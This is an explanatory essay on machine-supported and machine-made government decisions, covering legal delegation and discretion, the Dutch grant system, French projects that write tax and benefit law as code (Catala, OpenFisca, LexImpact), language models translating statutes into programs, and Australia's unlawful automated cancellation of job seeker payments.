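# Machine-supported and machine-made government decisions under a constitution

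## What it means for a person or a machine to decide

Governments use software to store legal rules, apply them to individual cases, search them for conflicts and, more recently, draft new ones. Dutch officials began to mechanise student grant payments as early as the mid-1960s. *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025) reports that by 2024, 70 per cent of the British government bodies in an official survey were piloting artificial intelligence (AI) or planning to use it.

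Much of this work takes place under a constitution, which gives public power to particular offices and limits how their holders may use it. Software is appealing here because a program can go on applying the same rules after ministers leave and governments fall. It might help keep constitutional and institutional rules in force over time while people still make the governing decisions, but whether it can depends first on what counts as deciding.

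A governance decision is a choice that someone makes with public power and that binds others. It can be as small as a decision about one person's benefit or as large as a regulation or law. The decision is machine-supported if an official makes it using information or advice from a machine and could decide differently. It is machine-made if a machine's output determines its content, whoever signs it.

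"Machine" covers two different technologies. Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, describes an algorithm as a set of defined steps that a computer follows, and gives the example of a grant for pensioners' electricity bills that a program awards by an "if A, then B" rule that someone wrote down. An AI system in Sales's sense learns from large amounts of data which outputs to give, so there may be no written rule to read. Both kinds can serve as rule-tracking tools, meaning software that records, applies, compares or searches legal rules. Some governments go further and write legal rules as a program that a computer can run, a practice known as rules as code.

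### Offices, powers and delegation

Under Australian tax law, an official can exercise a power that the statute gives to someone else. Section 8AAG of the Taxation Administration Act 1953 allows "the Commissioner" to remit, or cancel, interest on unpaid tax. The Commissioner can delegate this power, which means lawfully transferring it to another person or body, whose acts then count as official. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Commissioner had delegated it to whoever held the office of Deputy Commissioner, because no Commissioner could read every request, and an officer in Hobart, Ian Celantano, had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

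The section gives the power to an office rather than a named individual. When a Commissioner retires, the successor takes over the same power with the same limits, and Parliament need not pass the Act again. Rule continuity means that valid rules stay in force when officials and governments change, until someone lawfully amends or repeals them. A program that keeps applying a repealed rule breaks the law, even though its software has not changed.

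Under what English lawyers call the Carltona doctrine, a properly authorised officer in a minister's department can exercise a power that Parliament gives to the minister. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, warns against assuming that the doctrine also covers automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person permits "delegation" to a machine. Legislators mostly did not have machines in mind when they created these powers. The difficulty is greater in England because, as Sales explains, English public law developed around individual officials who had to account to the courts, and never treated the state as a single legal actor.

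English courts have accepted that an official may take advice without giving away the power to decide, provided the adviser does not dictate the result. Sales would apply this to machines, so that officials could lawfully use an automated system if they can show meaningful oversight of the decision, have the authority and competence to change it, and have considered all the relevant data. A token check would not be enough. Sales's example of an official giving up a power is a Home Secretary who acted as a rubber stamp for the advice of others.

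### Bound decisions, discretion and general rules

In a bound decision, the law allows only one outcome once the facts are settled, so the official has nothing to choose. Dutch speeding fines became bound decisions in 1990. Bovens and Zouridis (2002) recount in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that before then, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign had been missing. Under the new law, driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit cost a fixed sum whatever the circumstances. Cameras recorded the number plate and a computer sent out the fine.

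Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes. Section 8AAG gives the Commissioner considerable discretion: the Commissioner "may" remit interest where special circumstances make this fair and reasonable, or where it is "otherwise appropriate". Two conscientious officers could reach different results on the same file and both act lawfully. *Regulatory discretion* (Schmidt and Scott, 2021) describes two constitutional drawbacks of discretion: it transfers decisions from legislators to agencies and front-line officials, and it endangers the uniform application of fairness and equality norms.

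English law also forbids an official who holds a discretion to "fetter" it by following a policy blindly and refusing to consider the individual case. But Sales notes that the courts increasingly accept that a consistently applied policy, with room for exceptions, makes for better government. Software is very good at applying a policy consistently, but it leaves room for exceptions only if somebody designs it to.

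Individual decisions also differ from general rules, which settle in advance how officials will treat every case of a kind. Automation can influence the rule itself, as happened with Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes. The regulations counted earnings in the monthly period in which they arrived, because that gave the computer a simple input. When some claimants' normal payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday, their employers paid them on a different day, so two salaries could arrive in one period and sharply reduce the benefit for that period. The government defended the rule by pointing to the automated calculation of awards for many millions of claimants. In *Johnson*, a 2020 case that Sales discusses, the Court of Appeal held the arrangement irrational. Because the fault lay in the regulation and not in the computer's calculations, a person checking the arithmetic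 of each award would not have found it.

### One benefit claim in five steps

Bovens and Zouridis describe how computers replaced nearly all the officials who once ran the Dutch student grant system by hand. Suppose a student whose parents keep a small shop applies for a grant.

**Finding the facts.** The grant depended on the family's means. Small shopkeepers often lacked adequate accounts, so an official estimated their income. A machine can instead fetch a figure from the tax authority, which is quicker and harder to fudge. But once two agencies link their systems, sharing one definition of income is more efficient, and a definition made for taxation may begin to govern grants. A machine can also replace a recorded fact with a prediction, such as the risk ratings that the British Home Office once attached to visa applications.

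**Choosing the rule.** Someone must decide which scheme and which provision cover this student. A program can do this if the law has an if/then structure, which converts easily into a decision tree. The task is much harder to program where the law only lists interests that the official must weigh.

**Interpreting the rule.** The parents' expected contribution was deducted from the grant, but this could change if they counted as unwilling to pay. An official would decide how firmly a parent had to refuse in each family's case. A conventional program applies one interpretation to every family, which somebody chose when the program was written. Designers of the Dutch system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses to turn them into code, and the administrative court rejected their interpretation.

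The old officials had enormous latitude in weighing a student's circumstances. They sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They also gave a girl less than a boy on the ground that she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. A machine can apply fixed weights to recorded data, and it can't be influenced by seeing a student arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis count that as a gain, and cite research on comparable agencies in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. But the telephone calls are lost too, and some applicants will always have a relevant circumstance for which the form has no box.

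At first a superior signed the decision. By the early 1980s the computer proposed a result and the official pressed a button to accept it. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, the computer produced and printed the decision with no official involved, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

The button-pressing stage is hard to classify. Officials formally had an override, the power to replace a machine's output with a different decision, but in practice, Bovens and Zouridis write, they "merely pressed a button". Officials can lose this power in practice through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite reasons to doubt it, or through lack of time or information. A decision may therefore pass from machine-supported to machine-made even though the law hasn't changed and the same official still signs it.

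Judges have disagreed even about the last step, which looks like just posting a letter. In the *Pintarich* case, a taxpayer owed about 1.16 million Australian dollars, including about 335,000 in interest, and asked for the interest to be remitted. Celantano, a tax officer, typed data into a template, and in December 2014 the tax office's system sent a letter that he had not read. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. The taxpayer relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid. The tax office later remitted only part of the interest, and the taxpayer went to court.

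He lost by two judges to one in the Federal Court of Australia. The majority agreed with him about the natural meaning of the letter, but held that a decision to remit required both a conclusion and an outward act. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the letter was not a decision on that point. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the court should ask whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. Otherwise, Kerr reasoned, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an officer had privately been thinking. Kerr added that the expectation that every decision involves a human mental process was fast becoming "an artefact of the past".

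Applied without exception, the majority's test would mean that a fully automated system never decides anything, since nobody reaches a conclusion in the individual case. The two judges did not go that far. They called their test a general statement that might not suit every issue, and they thought the facts unusual. Kerr doubted that such facts would remain unusual. Legislatures can address the problem with a deeming clause, a statutory provision that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Kerr pointed to a similar provision in the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decision can be treated as that of a government agency. Such a clause settles the output's legal status but does not mean that a person exercised judgment in the case.

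### Human, automated and hybrid decisions

The old division between bound and discretionary acts describes how much freedom the law leaves, but not who or what uses it. A comparative study of European countries, China and the United States has proposed a second division to go with it. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) describes the study's method, in which national experts explained how their own legal systems would resolve seven hypothetical cases of automated decision-making. Ferrari Zumbini's concluding chapter in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* sorts administrative activity into entirely human, entirely automated and hybrid, in which a person and a machine both contribute.

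The two divisions can combine in different ways. A speed camera system is automated and bound. An official's decision to grant a social benefit after seeing an AI-generated score is hybrid and may be discretionary. Some bound procedures remain entirely manual, perhaps because an agency lacks the money or trained staff, or because politicians prefer them that way.

The hybrid class is the widest and the least informative, because knowing that a human took part is not enough to tell whether a decision was machine-supported or machine-made. The class includes the official who studies a score, finds something missing and departs from it, which is a machine-supported decision. It also includes the Dutch official at the button, who may only be signing a decision the machine has made.

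Ferrari Zumbini's more consequential claim is that automation moves discretion to an earlier point and often to different people. A doctor or official who ranks patients on a hospital waiting list one by one balances age, severity and other factors in each case. To automate the ranking, the authority must give each factor a weight in advance, and those weights then apply to every patient. Similarly, a town might ask a company for software to redraw its bus routes. Moving a stop by 900 metres might improve the network but leave some residents worse off. If the company delivers one optimised plan, a technician has already decided how to weigh travel time, cost and coverage, possibly without noticing. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that the town should ask for several plans with different weightings and pick one itself.

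Bovens and Zouridis had made much the same argument in 2002. They called the designers, legal staff and IT experts the new equivalents of the officials who used to deal with people face to face, because these specialists now settled what vague terms meant. Their travel-expenses example is good evidence that this happens, because a contestable reading of the law entered the code and it took a court to remove it. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) later extended the description to agencies that use data science to direct their resources.

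Agencies wrote guidelines long before they wrote code, and guidelines also settle cases in advance, as Ferrari Zumbini acknowledges. But an officer can depart from a guideline in an odd case, whereas a fully automated system allows this only if its designers provided for it. Germany avoids much of the problem by allowing full automation only where the official has no discretion. The difference is smaller in hybrid systems, where some discretion survives in the final check, if the official really makes one.

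### Three questions for every case

The first question is which particular person, if anyone, had the legal power, the information and the time to reach a different result in the case at hand. In the Dutch grant system after 1986, nobody did in a given case until the student objected.

It also matters who set the rule that the machine applied. For Universal Credit, whoever made the regulations set it, and a court could hold them to account for it. For Dutch travel expenses, the people who turned the statute into code set it. With a system that learns from data, there may be no single rule-maker, because one group chose the data, another chose the goal, and no one wrote down the pattern the system follows.

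The law is clearest on who answers for the result. Ferrari Zumbini finds that the public authority remains responsible across the countries studied. Spanish law attributes an automated act to the authority even when no civil servant took a direct part. Austria generally requires an authorised person to approve a written decision, though its federal tax law treats an automated one as approved because it came from the authority's own system. These rules establish whom a citizen can sue, but they do not establish legitimacy, the right of a decision-maker to decide for others, which is distinct from the quality of the decision and from public acceptance of it. They also do not ensure that the official who must defend a result in court ever saw the case, knew the weights or had any power to change the outcome.

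## France: writing tax and benefit law as a computer program

The designers of the Dutch student grant system had to interpret its rules before programming them, and French agencies face the same task on a larger scale. The French tax code has about 3,500 pages, and the public finance directorate (DGFiP) must use it to calculate what each taxpayer owes.

Researchers and officials in France have built several tools for writing tax and benefit law as code in the open, where lawyers and legislators can check it. OpenFisca is an open-source library of tax and benefit rules that other programs can use for calculations. LexImpact, a team inside the National Assembly, uses it to show members of parliament what an amendment would do. Mlang modernises the program that calculates income tax, and Catala is a programming language for writing statutes as code.

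### Replacing the 1990 tax program

The DGFiP, France's tax authority, designed its own programming language, M, in 1990. Three decades later the income tax still ran on 80,000 lines of M, according to *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021). Programmers had added 6,000 lines of C to do what M could not, and only a handful of experts could read the result. The software for French military pay, which involved 174 bonuses and supplements, failed badly. The state tried three times to modernise it, using contractors who had no real connection with the people who knew the rules. Some families received a pay cheque for three cents, and the state eventually scrapped the system.

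Mlang is a compiler, a program that translates code from one language into another. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) explains that its makers reconstructed what each instruction in M does, so that Mlang can translate the tax program into a modern language such as Python and do without the patches in C. They then ran it on private test cases that lawyers had written for the DGFiP. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) reports that Mlang passed all 476 usable cases for 2018, and that later tests covered the years to 2021. Passing shows that the new program gives the answers the tax authority expects, but the courts decide whether the authority has read the law correctly.

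By November 2020 the DGFiP was officially moving its production system to Mlang. Progress since then looks slow. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) still described outdated programming methods as an obstacle to updating the state's tax and benefit software. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the DGFiP has also used Catala to code parts of tax law, and most rules-as-code projects worldwide are at the pilot stage. In one pilot, New South Wales officials coded a community gaming regulation in 2020 and built a compliance tool on top of it.

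*Programming Languages and Law* (2022) makes a larger claim for the French project, that better code lets people understand and debate tax law in new ways. This requires people outside the tax authority to have a use for the code, and members of parliament had one.

### Simulating an amendment before the vote

A member of the Assembly who proposes a budget change needs to know what it would cost. Government answers could take weeks, which is too slow for a budget debate, according to *From Paris*, an article about LexImpact. Work on a simulator began in 2019, and the team officially joined the Assembly's staff in 2020.

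A member changes a figure in the simulator, such as a tax rate or an income threshold. OpenFisca then applies all the connected rules, including those the member did not change. Raising a social contribution, for example, may lower someone's income tax. The results cover invented households and the whole population, and the member can compare current law, the government's bill and the amendment. The public can use the simulator too, although members see more detailed budget figures. A second simulator shows how a change in funding rules would affect each of France's 36,000 municipalities.

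The simulator only supports decisions, since members remain free to vote as they choose after seeing its figures. But the Assembly now uses it routinely. A 2026 presentation from the Assemblée nationale on budget debates lists LexImpact's calculations among the sources for the budget rapporteur's analysis, alongside the government's impact study and public reports. A mistake in the model could therefore change what members think the state can afford, and they would have little chance of noticing it during a debate.

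LexImpact does not use AI for its core calculations, because AI output can vary and a parliament needs figures that others can reproduce. The team is experimenting with AI that detects changes in the law and flags figures that may need updating. A person still has to check each flagged figure, because the same number can mean different things in different provisions.

The team also runs a tool called the Law Implementation Barometer. For nearly every law since 2002, it lists the provisions that cannot take effect without a government decree and shows whether the government has published one. A member can use it to check whether a law from an earlier parliament still lacks its decrees. It does not track whether officials apply the law once the decrees are published.

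### How Catala turns a statute into a program

Merigoux and colleagues interviewed lawyers and programmers in a French administration about how they produced software together. The lawyers wrote a description of the law in ordinary language. The programmers then coded from it, often without going back to the statute, and spent hours on the phone asking the lawyers what the description meant. In Catala's method, a lawyer and a programmer write the code together.

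They copy the statute one paragraph at a time and write the code for each paragraph directly beneath it. Merigoux and colleagues demonstrate this on section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code, which covers profits from selling a home. Its first paragraph exempts the profit if the seller has owned and lived in the home for periods totalling at least two of the last five years. The pair must list all the information needed to apply this rule, such as the dates of ownership and residence, and decide whether the periods of ownership and residence have to overlap. They also have to define "two years", because Catala has no built-in unit for a year. A regulation counts each year as 365 days, so they write 730 days. Readers can check that number against the statutory text directly above it.

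The next step is to separate general rules from exceptions. Section 121 caps the exempt profit at $250,000, and a later paragraph raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples. Statutes usually put the general rule before the special cases, but a programmer normally has to test for the special cases first. Catala lets the programmer keep the statute's order by writing the $250,000 rule and then marking the $500,000 rule with the word "exception", which gives it priority. Exceptions can also have their own exceptions.

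Catala represents each such value in the form

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | c :- v⟩

where v is the general rule's result, c is the condition for applying it, and e₁ to eₙ are the exceptions. The program evaluates all the exceptions. If exactly one applies, it supplies the result. If none applies, the result is v when c is true and empty when c is false, so a gap in the rules shows up as a missing value. If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error and shows where in the code the competing rules are. For Merigoux and colleagues, such a conflict means "either programmer error, or a fatal flaw in the law".

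They tried the method on French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the Social Security Code and on executive orders. The program took about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law, and its results agreed with the official online simulator in every case they compared. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read the OpenFisca code behind it and found an unrelated mistake. OpenFisca had left out a rule that lifts an income cap for families with one child in France's overseas territories. The code has since been corrected. Comparing results had not revealed the mistake. They found it because OpenFisca's code was public and they had just worked through the same articles.

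### One family, two exceptions

Suppose that a statute grants families 100 euros a month. Exception A halves the benefit for families with a monthly income above 2,000 euros. Exception B guarantees the full sum to families with a disabled child. In a simplified form of Catala, the program would look like this:

```
definition benefit equals 100

exception definition benefit            (A)
  under condition income > 2000
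  consequence equals 50

exception definition benefit            (B)
  under condition disabled_child
  consequence equals 100
```

Four families apply:

| Monthly income | Disabled child | Exceptions that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | no | none | 100 |
| 2,400 | no | A | 50 |
| 1,800 | yes | B | 100 |
| 2,400 | yes | A and B | conflict error |

The last family has a good argument for 100 euros, because a guarantee means little if an income test can override it. But the agency can reply that Parliament wrote the income test without exempting anyone. If the statute sets no priority between A and B, its text does not settle the dispute, which is worth 600 euros a year to the family.

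A programmer can remove the error in seconds by marking one rule as an exception to the other, but in doing so makes law for every family in the same position. The family gets 100 euros if B is marked as an exception to A, and 50 euros if A is marked as an exception to B.

In an ordinary programming language, the question might never come up. A program that tests for income first, and for the disabled child only if the income is low, pays this family 50 euros, while one that tests in the opposite order pays 100. Both run without an error, and neither programmer has to notice that there was a choice. Catala produces no result until somebody answers the question, and the answer then sits beside the statute, where a lawyer can object to it. The answer should come from a body with the legal power to decide, such as the legislature or, in a dispute, a court.

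The error appears only if someone runs the program on a family that meets both conditions, and a real statute has far more combinations of conditions than anyone would test by hand. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that generates test cases for Catala programs. The tool runs the program on one example, records which conditions led to the result, and works out new examples that would meet a different set of conditions. It produced hundreds of thousands of different cases from code for French and US laws in less than seven hours of computing time. A drafting office could use such a tool on a bill, find the family with 2,400 euros, and ask Parliament which exception should prevail before anyone applies for the benefit.

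### When several people code the same law

A coder who finds an ambiguous word in a statute can pick one meaning and continue without triggering an error. Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley studied this in 2021 with legally trained people who coded provisions of Australia's Copyright Act. According to Bae's summary, the coders' versions diverged unless they had first agreed on key terms. The group developed this finding into a method for validating code in 2023. Agreeing on terms first makes the code more consistent, but it also means that a few coders decide what the statute means before any citizen can dispute it.

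The choice of reading can have large effects. Bae cites Coppola (2026), who coded competing readings of Italy's electoral law, ran them on data from the 2022 election, and found that different readings gave seats to different deputies.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026) measures this kind of disagreement when language models do the coding. Nine models each turned ten provisions of EU law into decision trees. A logic solver then searched each pair of trees for combinations of facts on which they gave different answers. Of the 304 pairs with enough structure in common for a useful comparison, only about half always agreed. Qwen 3.5 disagreed with its peers in 32 per cent of its pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 71 per cent.

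One disputed case involved a system for police forces that infers people's race from their faces. Under Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, four models' trees prohibited the system and four allowed it. The difference came from a clause on law enforcement that the European Commission and civil-society groups also read differently. Other disagreements came from plain mistakes, such as one model treating a rule about the burden of proof in consumer contracts as an extra condition. The models were given only the text of each article, whereas lawyers would also consult guidelines and case law, so they might well disagree less often. Vernie and Grabmair also point out that their method cannot detect an error that all the versions share.

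### Language models that write the code

Coding the law by hand is slow. Merigoux and colleagues needed four two-hour sessions to code about 15 per cent of section 121. Language models could do it much faster. They have improved quickly, although the tests from 2025 and 2026 measure different things.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on American benefit rules. Researchers asked the model to fill in a template of the rules for food assistance in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got all the income and asset limits wrong without documents, but got nearly every category completely right when given passages from official policy documents.

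Writing a working program was harder. The researchers chose Georgia's rules on who must register for work to receive food assistance. A short prompt produced a program that gave incorrect results, and a detailed prompt produced one that was partly correct. In a third approach, the model summarised the policy, sketched the logic and then wrote the code, but the program did not run. The summary had already misstated the law by making registration compulsory for people aged 51 to 59 and leaving out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six.

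Lorenzo and colleagues tested models on Catala itself, using 89 provisions of French law on subjects such as housing benefits and inheritance. They compared the models' code with the published human version. GPT-4.1 wrote grammatically valid Catala for 2 per cent of the provisions when given no examples and for 89 per cent when given sixteen. The best of the smaller models reached 93 per cent after training on published Catala code. Grammatically valid code can still get the law wrong. One model dropped an exception that the French text introduced with "sauf" (except), and others added dates that were not in the text.

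By October 2026 the best model could write a program that made no errors on a set of American tax returns. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, then tested the programs on accountant-prepared returns that the models had not seen. GPT-6's program got 95 per cent of the returns right at the first attempt, and all of them after GPT-6 revised the code using a separate set of worked returns. The same kind of revision raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 52.5 to 95 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 55 to 92.5 per cent. When GPT-6 calculated the tax without writing a program, it got 38 per cent of returns exactly right, or 66 per cent with web search. Even a very capable model therefore does better if it writes the rules as code and uses the code to do the calculation.

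Forms are easier to encode than statutes, because the tax authority has already interpreted the law and set out the calculation line by line. Bae worked on the harder task, using the Korean statutory rules on which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and procurement benefits. Most tests compare a program's output with an answer that someone wrote after reading the same law. Bae instead used 10,901 statements of status from listed companies' annual reports. These show how companies applied the law, which may not always be how a court would apply it.

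Bae's own coded version of the rules agreed with 83 to 86 per cent of the statements. Coding one more provision, which let some companies keep their old status until 31 March 2018, raised this to between 89 and 90 per cent. The provision appears in the addenda to an amendment rather than in the main text of the statute, so a coder could easily miss it.

Four language models then wrote versions of the rules from different selections of the law. In exploratory comparisons, giving the models the right provisions raised the programs' scores less when Bae graded them against the companies' statements than when he graded them against his own reading. Evidently, a program can score well partly because it matches the grader's interpretation.

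### Does code freeze the law?

The main argument for coded law is that two families with the same facts get the same answer, whichever office handles the claim. A second argument is that coding exposes gaps and contradictions early enough for a legislature to fix them. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) gives an American example. GPT-4o struggled to find an inconsistency in the tax code without an expert's guidance, but the inconsistency could be detected reliably once the provisions were written as formal rules.

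Critics object that code freezes one interpretation. Lorenzo and colleagues accept that Catala makes the programmer commit to a single reading, but they argue that this lets the programmer work it out thoroughly enough to find its gaps and inconsistencies. But a program cannot take a new argument into account. If it pays 50 euros to the family with a disabled child, a few years of identical decisions may make that reading look much more settled than it was.

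Vague legal terms make this worse. One response is to leave them out of the code, as *Machina Pauliana* (2026) does for a Dutch insolvency rule that lets a trustee undo transactions harmful to creditors. Hand-written Catala code applies the fixed part of the rule, and a language model applies the vague terms using past judgments. This avoids fixing the meaning of the vague terms in code, but it leaves the hardest part of the decision to the language model, which is less predictable than the Catala program.

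The usual reply is that code can change, just as statutes can. Catala programmers can attach dates to a rule. For example, one published housing-benefit rule applies from 1 January through 30 September 2023. When the amount changes, the programmer adds a new version and keeps the old one, so the program still applies the March 2023 rule to a claim for that month. If a court rejects an interpretation, the programmer can find the relevant paragraph of law, correct the code beneath it and recalculate every affected case, which is far faster than correcting a thousand separate decisions by a thousand officials.

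This reply works for the software, but someone still has to make the change. In Australia, the software for job seeker payments stayed the same after Parliament had amended the law. Keeping track of dates is also harder than it seems. The Korean provision had its own expiry date, and lawyers still dispute what happened to the companies afterwards. Language models do not yet solve this reliably. Bae cites a test by Cymbler (2026) in which a model with a standard document search never retrieved the correct version of French tax provisions.

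Legal review also has weaknesses. Merigoux and colleagues gave 18 French law students a short introduction to Catala and showed them code for the first paragraph of section 121. The code contained a deliberately reversed comparison sign. After a question session, seven students said they could certify that the code matched the law exactly, but five of them had missed the error. Merigoux and colleagues found this result encouraging after a two-hour course, and lawyers who knew the statute would probably do better.

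Publishing the code lets many more people look for mistakes, which is how the one in OpenFisca was found. When Digital Government Hub reported its experiments, no government agency in the United States had made its code for benefit eligibility open source. A claimant there could read the statute and the decision letter, but not the line of code that determined which of two exceptions applied.

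## Australia's job seeker payments: the law changed and the software did not

In April 2022, the Australian Parliament amended the rule for cancelling unemployment payments so that officials "may", rather than "must", reduce or cancel a payment. The software kept cancelling payments automatically until July 2024. The fullest account of what went wrong is the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The Ombudsman investigates federal agencies and can recommend changes, but cannot overturn their decisions.

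### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

Since July 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised people who repeatedly fail to do the tasks required for income support, such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy and the computer system, and a separate agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits. Contractors known as employment services providers set most people's tasks.

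Everyone starts in the Green Zone. A person who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves to the Warning Zone. After three demerits in six months, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. Anyone who proves unable to meet the requirements returns to the Green Zone, and the others enter the Penalty Zone.

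In the Penalty Zone, a person loses one week's payment for the first failure without a reasonable excuse and two weeks' payment for the second. The third leads to cancellation, after which the person receives nothing for four weeks and has to apply again. Most recipients have few other resources. In 2025 the usual payment was between A$715.10 and A$836.50 a fortnight, while one estimate put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978.

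At the third failure, an official at Services Australia decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the person did not, the official recorded the failure and the system cancelled the payment. This process fitted the statute until April 2022, because section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act required a penalty for persistent failures without a reasonable excuse. Cancellation at the third failure was therefore a bound decision, and automating it took no choice away from the official.

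### "Must" becomes "may"

The amending Act left both conditions in place but replaced "must" with "may" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2022). An official who had rejected someone's excuse now also had to decide whether cancellation was the right response. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

Neither the system nor the officials' routine included this extra step. Once an official recorded the failure, the payment still stopped automatically. The cancellation was therefore machine-made, although the law now required a discretionary decision.

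The Act has a deeming clause, section 6A, which treats a program's decisions as those of the Secretary, the department's most senior official. The Ombudsman still concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. Australian courts have not settled whether every discretion must be exercised by a person, as the Ombudsman acknowledges in its guidance. The objection to these cancellations holds either way, because neither a person nor the program considered whether to cancel.

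DEWR's *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee* (2025) gives a total of 985 decisions affecting 964 people. The figure of 9,642 is a copying error that arose because the mark for footnote 2 comes directly after "964" in the Ombudsman's report. A further 45 people lost their payments automatically after the July 2024 pause, because DEWR did not pause cancellations under section 42AM until September. That section covers people who do not meet a requirement to re-engage within four weeks of being notified.

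### Why nobody changed the program

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the purpose of the amendment was "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". It had not intended to change how officials worked.

Services Australia asked about the new wording in April 2021, when the bill was still a draft. It had noticed that the word "must" had been removed and wrote that a meeting was "critically important". The agencies met within days. DEWR then repeated by email that the bill would support existing processes, and noted that Services Australia had identified no effects on its own work. The Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia raised the matter again.

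DEWR's policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew how much of the process was automated. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood what the new wording would do. They later said that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

The software implemented what the department had intended, but Parliament had enacted a broad discretion. Officials could not ignore that discretion merely because its drafters had expected nothing to change.

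Both agencies had quality checks, but none found the error. DEWR tested new software releases against its business rules, the department's instructions for what the system should do. Those rules had not changed with the law either, so software that followed them would pass. Services Australia had a team that investigated serious harm to customers and a quality system that looked for decisions without legal support, but the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

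The consultancy Deloitte finished reviewing the system for DEWR in June 2025 and could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, it also found that the framework's rules were hard to trace to the legislation. Deloitte later agreed to refund part of its fee because it had used generative AI on the report, which contained factual errors. But there is other evidence that the software was unreliable. DEWR counted 1,326 people affected by separate programming faults, one of which programmers had created while fixing others.

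### Ten months from warning to pause

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2022 | The amendment takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers advising DEWR on another issue raise the problem |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The Secretary pauses cancellations under section 42AF(2), without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
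| 27 November 2024 | DEWR staff brief the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | The Secretary gives a Senate committee the figure of 964 people |

DEWR took almost six weeks just to ask formally for advice. The Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped cancelling payments in September 2023, when it knew only that there was a risk. But after the draft advice in March 2024, it should have acted well before July. An unlawful cancellation did far more harm than an unnecessary pause would have, because a pause would have meant paying some people who had missed their tasks, while a cancellation took four weeks' income from someone who was probably already poor.

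The old rule also remained in letters and guidelines. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the case, describes a February 2025 letter in which Services Australia still threatened cancellation after the next failure. DEWR apparently did not update its guidelines for providers until June.

### A safeguard that stayed in draft

The 2022 Act also required the Secretary to make a Digital Protections Framework, a set of binding rules for DEWR's use of technology to monitor and penalise job seekers. The rules were to cover natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy, accessibility and freedom from bias.

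Parliament set no deadline for the framework, and more than four years later DEWR has still not met its duty to make one. It worked on drafts in 2022 and 2023, then postponed the framework so that it would match planned government-wide rules on automated decisions. The Ombudsman answered that the Secretary could have made a framework and revised it later. DEWR consulted the public on a draft in September 2026 and is still considering the responses.

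The framework might not have prevented the error. DEWR's draft called for quality assurance of automated processes, which the Ombudsman thought could have reduced the risk. But DEWR said many of the draft's protections already existed, and its existing checks had missed the problem.

The Ombudsman made seven recommendations. Cancellations under section 42AF(2) should not resume until the whole process complies with the law, and the Secretary should make the framework. The agencies should also agree, at the start of drafting any legislation, who will check the automated systems it affects. The other four cover yearly training in the use of discretion, continuing checks that the law is being followed, a plan for correcting large-scale errors, and faster action when errors appear. DEWR accepted all seven, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it.

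### Compensation for a decision nobody made

To compensate the 964 people, DEWR tried to work out what officials would have decided if they had used their discretion. DEWR's *Standard Operating Procedures Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration* told reviewers to ask whether an official would probably have let the person keep the payment. Relevant circumstances included unsafe housing, illness, domestic violence, a death in the family and difficulty using computers. Reviewers could also consider facts learned since the cancellation.

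By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation in 651 cases, and 604 people had received a total of A$872,963.80. If the reviewers were roughly right, the missing step would probably have allowed about two-thirds of those affected to keep their payments under the law as it stood. But because the decision was discretionary, a reviewer years later can only estimate what an official would have done.

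The Ombudsman found this approach neither fair nor reasonable. The cancellations were unlawful even if a proper decision might have had the same result. People rejected at the first review had to find evidence from up to three years earlier to correct the government's mistake. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with an average of 16 per cent of people using the employment service.

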